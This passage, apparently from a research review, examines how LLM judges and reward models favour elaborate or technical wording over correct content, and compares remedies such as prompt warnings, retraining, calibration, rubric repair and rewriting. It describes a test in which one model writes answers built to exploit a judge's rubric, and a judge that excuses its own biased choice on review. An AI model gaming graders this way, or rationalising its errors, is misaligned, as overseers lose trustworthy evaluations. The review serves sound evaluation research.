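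There is less evidence that training on such scores changes how a model writes. *DSPA* (2026) examined which internal features of a small Gemma model were most affected by preference data. Far more of these features concerned tone, hedging and similar aspects of conversation than in a random selection. Preference data can evidently teach style, but this result doesn't show that they teach formality. The difference between Llama's Base and Instruct versions is also consistent with the loop, but post-training changed several things at once.

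The clearest test so far found no effect of preference training on how often a model writes "rather than". The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, released versions from successive stages of post-training, and Zamaraeva and colleagues had each version write research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. In papers based on 2026 abstracts, the phrase appeared 0.44 times per 1,000 words before preference training and 0.22 times after it. In those based on 2019 abstracts, the rate was 0.04 before and 0.09 after. GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3 had slightly favoured the phrase, but preference training did not consistently increase its use. The test covers one small model and fairly few uses of the phrase, so it can't rule out an effect in commercial models.

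Given the titles and abstracts of 200 papers from 2019, GPT-6-sol used "rather than" 1.98 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.11 in the original papers and 0.08 for GPT-4o. OpenAI's training data aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether preference scores caused the increase between the two models.

Language models also help select the data for later models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o supplied the labels for UltraFeedback and Tülu 3, and *Data Caricatures* (2025) lists pretraining filters that use a language model to rate the quality of text. A judge's preferences can therefore influence both the text a later model is trained on and the answers it learns to prefer. None of these studies traces a preference for elaborate wording from one judge, through a model trained on its scores, to the next judge. Researchers could test the middle step by giving each version of Tülu 3 the same everyday questions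 and measuring whether its answers become more formal or technical after preference training.

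## Trials of methods that separate wording from substance

A developer whose judge rewards elaborate wording can add a warning to the prompt, retrain the judge, tighten its rubric, or rewrite the answers before the judge scores them. Each of these fixes can also cause harm, for example by making the judge mark down technical terms that an answer needs. A useful test therefore has to detect both the original bias and any harm from the fix.

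### An audit with four versions of each answer

One such test starts from questions with known answers and uses four versions of the answer to each:

| | Plain | Elaborate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure. | Physical activity assists in the maintenance of normotension. |
| Wrong | Exercise causes lasting high blood pressure. | Sustained physical exertion precipitates chronic hypertension. |

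The judge compares each correct version with each wrong one in both orders, so that any preference for the first answer cancels out. It may declare a tie, which counts as half a correct choice. Human readers make the same comparisons, and a subject expert checks that the rewrites did not change the claims.

Suppose the judge picks the correct answer 92% of the time when both answers are plain, but only 74% of the time when the wrong one is elaborate. The claims are the same in both cases, so the wording accounts for the 18-point drop. If human readers fall from 90% to 82% on the same pairs, the judge's bias is 10 points by the human standard, which subtracts the 8-point human drop, and 18 points by the rubric standard.

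The Bradley–Terry model converts these rates into a bonus for elaborate wording. A rate of 92% puts the correct answer's lead at ln(0.92/0.08) ≈ 2.44, and 74% puts it at ln(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05, so the bonus is about 1.4. The same model predicts the remaining comparisons, along with the results for a judge with no bonus and for one that gives elaborate wording a penalty of 0.8:

| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Bonus of 1.4 | No bonus | Penalty of 0.8 |
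|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Plain | Elaborate | 74% | 92% | 96% |
| Elaborate | Plain | 98% | 92% | 84% |
| Elaborate | Elaborate | 92% | 92% | 92% |

When only the wrong answer is elaborate, the target accuracy is therefore 92%, not 100%. A judge that reaches 96% now penalizes elaborate wording, which is called *overcorrection*, and its accuracy drops to 84% when the correct answer is the elaborate one. A test that puts elaborate wording only on wrong answers can't detect overcorrection, because a judge that always picked the plain answer would get a perfect score.

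Real judges may not fit a model that only adds a bonus for elaborate wording. If a judge's accuracy fell to 80% when both answers were elaborate, the bonus couldn't be the reason, because both answers would get it. The judge would be missing errors in technical prose that it catches in plain prose, and removing the bonus wouldn't fix that.

Two more comparisons, between the plain and elaborate versions of the same answer, measure the register effect directly. With 200 questions, the audit would need 1,200 comparisons in total. Soumik puts the cost of judging a pair in both orders at about $0.001 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4, so the judge's part of the audit would cost roughly $1 to $18, far less than the human readers.

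None of the trials below reports how often a judge picks a correct elaborate answer over a wrong plain one, so they give only indirect evidence on whether these methods overcorrect.

### Warnings in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore style. This instruction didn't stop Llama and Qwen from marking down casual essays, and results from other prompts are mixed.

Ji and colleagues prompted their judges to consider the influence of style before scoring each research idea. These are the results for the four general-purpose judges, averaged over the three conditions, without and then with the prompt:

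| Judge | Better idea scores higher | Plain strong idea beats packaged weak one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.90 → 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.62 → 0.55 | 0.63 → 0.59 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.46 → 0.73 | 0.57 → 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 → 0.17 | 0.12 → 0.15 |

The prompt made the best judge, Qwen3.5-4B, worse. Its fall from 0.90 to 0.77 is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and its scores also moved more when only the style changed. The larger Qwen model improved substantially on both rates, although its scores also became more sensitive to style. A developer could not have predicted this pattern from the models' sizes or starting points, and so would have to test the prompt on the judge they plan to use.

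Yin and colleagues had more success with a warning that names the specific bias. They also tried self-debiasing, in which the judge makes its choice, looks for signs of the named bias in that choice and then decides again. For comparison, they used a separate critic that other researchers had trained to spot four biases, none of which involves citations. These are the shares of correct choices when the false answer came with invented citations and scholarly phrases:

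| Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-debiasing | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |

The warning worked best for all three judges. Of the 106 questions that Claude got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and self-debiasing corrected 28. When Claude reviewed its own choice, it typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still concluded that its choice was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. The warning avoids this problem because it comes before the judge has made a choice to defend.

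Naming the bias helps. Claude's accuracy rose to 84.4% when Yin and colleagues named the reliance on authority, but only to 80.8% when they asked it to look for "any systematic bias" in its choice. Ji and colleagues' prompt is about style in general, which could be one reason it did worse. An invented citation is also much easier to identify than a sentence that is slightly too formal.

The citations appear only on false answers, so these gains could include overcorrection. A judge that distrusted every citation would do as well here as one that weighed them properly. For Claude, the warning corrected 62 errors but raised the number of correct choices by only 59, so it must have turned three correct choices into wrong ones. Testing true answers with real citations against false answers without any would show whether the warning does more harm there.

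Yin and colleagues tested self-debiasing on seven biases, and it beat the standard prompt in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias. But it needs extra calls to the model, and none of the seven biases concerns register alone.

### Reasoning, swapping and other general strategies

Soumik compared nine strategies, including the plain baseline prompt. The style test concerns markdown rather than formality of wording, but it shows how general remedies affect a preference unrelated to content.

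Asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict reduced their preference for markdown the most, but much of it remained. On a scale from −1 to +1, the preference fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning also shifted judges towards longer answers. GPT-4o went from near neutrality on length (−0.04) to favouring padded answers (+0.26), and Claude went from −0.12 to +0.06. Elaborate answers are often longer, so using reasoning to reduce a bonus for style could increase the bonus for length.

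Swapping the order of the answers changed the markdown preference by at most 0.06. This makes sense, because swapping changes neither an answer's formatting nor how elaborate it is.

Swapping the order of the answers also lowered accuracy on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. Under Soumik's rule, a verdict that changes with the order becomes a tie, which is always wrong on LLMBar. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3%. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%, the largest gain on that benchmark.

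On ordinary answers, the best strategy combined reasoning, a rubric and a swap. It raised Claude's agreement with human votes from 58.0% to 69.5%, but it also raised Claude's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.73. A judge can therefore agree with people more often while its stylistic bias gets worse, so overall agreement is a poor test of whether a remedy for that bias has worked.

Some of Soumik's figures differ between passages. Soumik gives the size of the test set as 225 pairs in one passage and 375 in others, apparently because the larger total includes pairs added in revision. Soumik also reports in one place that three improvements in agreement survive a correction for multiple comparisons, and in another that only two do. The two counts differ over Claude's gain of 7.3 points from reasoning alone. Its p-value is 0.0009 in a regression and 0.004 in McNemar's test, which compares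 how many verdicts changed in each direction. The threshold for the third-smallest of 20 p-values is about 0.0028, so the gain survives the correction only if the regression's p-value is used.

### Telling the judge which style it is reading

Ji and colleagues also built a separate model, SciStyleExtractor, that reads each idea before the judge does. It leaves the judge itself unchanged but gives it the type of style, how far that style departs from neutral presentation, and an instruction such as not to reward verbosity.

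To train the extractor, the researchers ran the judge twice on each idea, once with an ideal description of the style and once with the extractor's description. They then adjusted the extractor to minimise

KL(P_ideal ‖ P_extractor),

where each P is the probability the judge gives to each possible output. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the extractor learns to write descriptions that affect the judge in the same way as the ideal ones. They also tested descriptions from a strong language model without this training.

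| Set-up | Style index (lower is steadier) | Better idea scores higher | Plain strong idea beats packaged weak one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| Style-aware prompt | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.571 |
| Untrained descriptions | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.853 |
| Trained extractor | 0.501 | 0.759 | 0.899 |

With the untrained descriptions, Qwen3.5-4B overcorrected. It preferred the plain strong idea to the packaged weak one in every comparison, but it scored the better idea higher in only 50% of the ordinary pairs, down from 80%, and its style index doubled from 0.64 to 1.28. Some of those ordinary pairs compared an idea with added information against the plain version. If the judge was penalizing anything that looked embellished, it could easily have marked the added information down as padding.

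The trained extractor did much better on both win rates. The style index also improved on average, but only because of Qwen3.5-4B and the erratic Llama-3.1-8B. It worsened for Qwen3.5-27B, rising from 0.28 to 0.51, and for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 0.37 to 0.49. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that most of the gain comes from recognising substance.

According to the paper, the extractor may determine that a change is "stylistic rather than substantive". If its description can also indicate that a change is substantive, the judge gets a hint about which ideas are weak, and the better win rates would partly reflect a second assessment of quality. The researchers could check this by limiting the description to the type of style and repeating the tests.

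The extractor was also trained on only 2,000 pairs. Ji and colleagues tested it on kinds of hype they defined themselves, so it might not detect needless jargon in an answer to a medical question.

### Retraining on pairs in which jargon loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the reward models themselves by training them further on pairs in which the answer with jargon always lost. To make these pairs, they took pairs from the Skywork training data in which neither answer contained jargon and had GPT-4o add technical terms to the losing answer. They also mixed in ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep the data from drifting too far from normal.

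The miscalibration rate for jargon fell by 17.1 percentage points, while average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The same method reduced the rate by 22.8 points for vagueness but only 3.4 for length. The rate rose for two other features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for structured formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection. Before retraining, the models chose structured answers about as often as people did and flattering ones less often, so a further penalty moved them away from human preferences.

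Some of the jargon result could be overcorrection too. Human majorities chose the jargon version in 20.9% of pairs, so a reward model that always rejected jargon would have a miscalibration rate of 20.9%. The retrained models started above 50% and therefore ended at about 33% or higher, which is worse than always rejecting jargon. So this rate can't show whether they learned when jargon is unhelpful or just learned to penalize it.

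The training pairs did little to teach the reward models the difference, because in every new pair the jargon was in the worse answer, and no new pair had a good technical answer beating a poor plain one. A simple fix would be to put the jargon in the better answer in half of the new pairs and still label that answer the winner. Jargon would then appear equally often in winning and losing answers, so a reward model couldn't use it to predict which answer wins.

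A blanket rule against technical terms would do the most harm where precision matters. If a physiologist asked how exercise reduces body fat, a judge trained to penalize such terms might choose "Exercise burns fat" over an answer that mentions adipocyte lipolysis. This loss would barely lower scores on a general benchmark if few of its questions depend on a technical term. Bharadwaj and colleagues call RewardBench a coarse measure of how useful a reward model is in practice.

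### Retraining against many biases at once

Zhou and colleagues trained judges against 12 biases together, including concreteness, the one closest to jargon. GPT-4o wrote extra losing answers that contained subtle errors and displayed one of the tempting features. For reward models, the training minimised

−ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ) + Σ exp(s̃ᵢ/τ)) ],

where s⁺ is the winner's score, s⁻ is the ordinary loser's, each s̃ᵢ is the score of a loser with a tempting feature, and τ controls how sharply the formula reacts to differences. The result is close to zero only if the winner's score is well above all the others. For LLM judges, the researchers used reinforcement learning and rewarded correct verdicts.

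They then measured the share of correct verdicts that became wrong when a rewriter removed the feature from the better answer or added it to the worse one. For an LLM judge based on Qwen2.5-7B, training with the biased examples reduced this share from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without those examples reduced it only to 20.7%, so the examples account for more than half of the improvement. For a reward model based on the same Qwen model, the share fell from 33.3% after ordinary training to 12.2%.

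On JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons with clear right answers, accuracy fell from 60.9% to 58.3% for the Qwen reward model and from 60.6% to 56.6% for a Llama reward model. The LLM judge scored 49.7%, compared with 53.4% when it was trained without the biased examples.

Another result looks like overcorrection. After training, the Qwen reward model was right on 75.5% of the original pairs and 80.5% of the altered ones. A judge unaffected by the features should be about equally accurate on both. The model was more accurate when the worse answer had the features, which suggests that it now penalises them. But the rewriter may have damaged the worse answers, which would make the altered pairs easier for any judge. The figures also combine several biases, so they don't show whether the model learned to penalise technical terms.

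Judges trained specifically to grade can also be more vulnerable. When the misleading feature was concreteness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 1.7% of its correct verdicts, while Auto-J and Prometheus, two smaller models trained for grading, changed 75.1% and 68.6%. Their training didn't prevent these errors, but it may not be the main cause, because both models are also older and weaker in general.

### Correcting the judge's confidence afterwards

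A developer who can't retrain a judge can still adjust its output, as style control does for rankings. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this idea to individual verdicts. The method, CallM, uses a set of human choices to correct the judge's confidence within groups of similar pairs. For one group and one range of confidence, the bias is

| average of (Y − f) |,

where f is the judge's confidence in the first answer and Y is 1 if people prefer that answer and 0 if they don't.

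Suppose a judge is 80% confident in the more formal answer across a set of pairs, and people prefer that answer in 65% of them. CallM would lower the judge's confidence to about 65%. The judge would still choose the formal answer, because a verdict changes only when the correction moves the confidence across 50%.

On five benchmarks, CallM reduced this kind of error and improved the judges' predictions. Its developers defined groups by position, length and model family, so someone would have to add a group for register. They prove that the method can also correct a judge's errors on a group nobody has defined, if the numerical representation of the text captures those errors, but the guarantee is stronger for defined groups.

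CallM corrects a judge's average error. If a judge gives jargon too much credit in half the pairs and too little in the other half, the errors can cancel, and CallM would not correct them unless it could distinguish the two kinds of pair. It also uses human choices as the standard, so it would preserve any undeserved credit that people give to formal wording.

### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric can allow a judge to reward polished wording even when the answer is wrong. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that allows 30 days to return electronics. A judge told to reward "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may give a high score to a fluent reply that wrongly promises 60 days.

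The test of how easily a rubric can be exploited used three language models. The first wrote answers meant to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. The second scored each answer from 0 to 10. The third, which didn't see the scores, decided whether the high-scoring answers were real exploits. The fool rate is the share of attempts that scored at least 7 and that the third model labelled as exploits.

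Roy and colleagues then repaired the criteria with a fixed set of edits. Some edits say what not to reward, some cap the score of an answer with a particular fault, and some replace an abstract quality with something a judge can observe. They kept an edit only if it lowered the fool rate without making judges agree much less. The fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, and agreement between judges fell from 0.531 to 0.519 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they ignored agreement in choosing edits, the fool rate fell to 29.9% and agreement to 0.488.

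The exact rates are uncertain, because a majority of human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits that the third model flagged. The attacks could also use any trick, including invented facts, so the improvement isn't specific to wording. But the edits would be easy to adapt. For the exercise question, one could combine the earlier instruction to credit only necessary technical terms with a cap of 2 points on any answer that gets the effect backwards.

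A longer rubric isn't enough by itself. In Soumik's comparison, a rubric with five criteria changed agreement with human votes by −1.0 to +2.2 points, none of them statistically significant changes. On LLMBar, the rubric lowered Llama 3.3's accuracy from 66.5% to 58.5%.

### Reference answers

A judge given a correct reference answer can check claims against it and rely less on how an answer sounds. Soumik implemented such a strategy but left it out of the main comparison. In the Polish legal exam, the LLM judge often disagreed with the committee even though it had a reference answer.

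Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, gave four judges a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme for 224 handwritten answers to high-school mathematics exams. The judges' scores still differed from the expert's by two or more points on 26% to 49% of the answers. A second human grader, who marked a sample of 50, never differed from the expert by that much. All four judges were more accurate on solutions written by language models. Gemini 3 Pro was off by two or more points on 12.8% of those solutions, compared with 28.7% of the handwritten answers.

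Gemini's marking doesn't seem to be biased against the way students write, since most of its 64 large errors concerned the mathematics rather than the presentation. In 26 cases it misjudged how serious a mistake was, often by giving credit that the marking scheme didn't allow, and in 20 it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. In the other 18, it misread solutions with unusual formatting or skipped steps.

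No trial seems to have measured the register effect with and without a reference answer. A reference might even create a preference for its own wording. If it uses the word "normotension", a judge could give more credit to answers that repeat the term than to those that say "normal blood pressure". Running the judge once with a plain reference and once with a technical one would show whether this happens.

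### Rewriting both answers into one register

The most direct remedy is to remove the difference in wording. A language model would rewrite both answers in plain words, and the judge would compare the rewrites. For example, "Sustained physical exertion precipitates chronic hypertension" would become "Regular hard exercise causes lasting high blood pressure", which is much easier to recognise as false.

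There appears to be no published test of whether rewriting both answers in the same style makes verdicts more accurate when the originals differ in register. The closest is in *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite two competing models' answers in the same attractive or humorous style, to reduce judges' preference for their own answers. With the attractive style, the self-preference score fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3% to 1.4% for Llama-3.1-70B. With the humorous style, it fell from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5-7B.

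Giving both texts the same style evidently removes part of what the judges were responding to, but that part may not have been the formality of the wording. After the rewrite, DeepSeek had written both texts, so a judge could no longer recognise its own phrasing. The rewrites may also have blurred real differences in quality, which would weaken any preference.

Mao and colleagues found much less benefit when they rewrote 72 badly graded student answers in a standard format. The grading was still bad for 88.9% of them. Because the answers were chosen for being badly graded, some would probably have been graded better on a second attempt anyway, so the rewriting may have helped even less than this figure suggests. The result fits the evidence that most of the judges' errors were about mathematics, which rewriting an answer in a different format can't correct.

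Rewriting can also change the content. Annotators checked 40 of Ji and colleagues' plain versions and found that 2 had changed the scientific substance. At that rate, rewriting both answers would change the substance of at least one in about 10% of pairs. A rewriter might also correct the false answer without flagging the change, or replace a precise term with a vague one. Telling the rewriter to keep every claim, and to explain necessary technical terms instead of replacing them, would reduce these risks but not remove them.

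A developer could have the model judge each pair of answers twice, once as written and once after rewriting them to match in register. If the verdict stays the same, the difference in register probably didn't decide it. If the verdict changes, either the wording mattered or the rewrite altered the content, and a person can read both versions to find out which.
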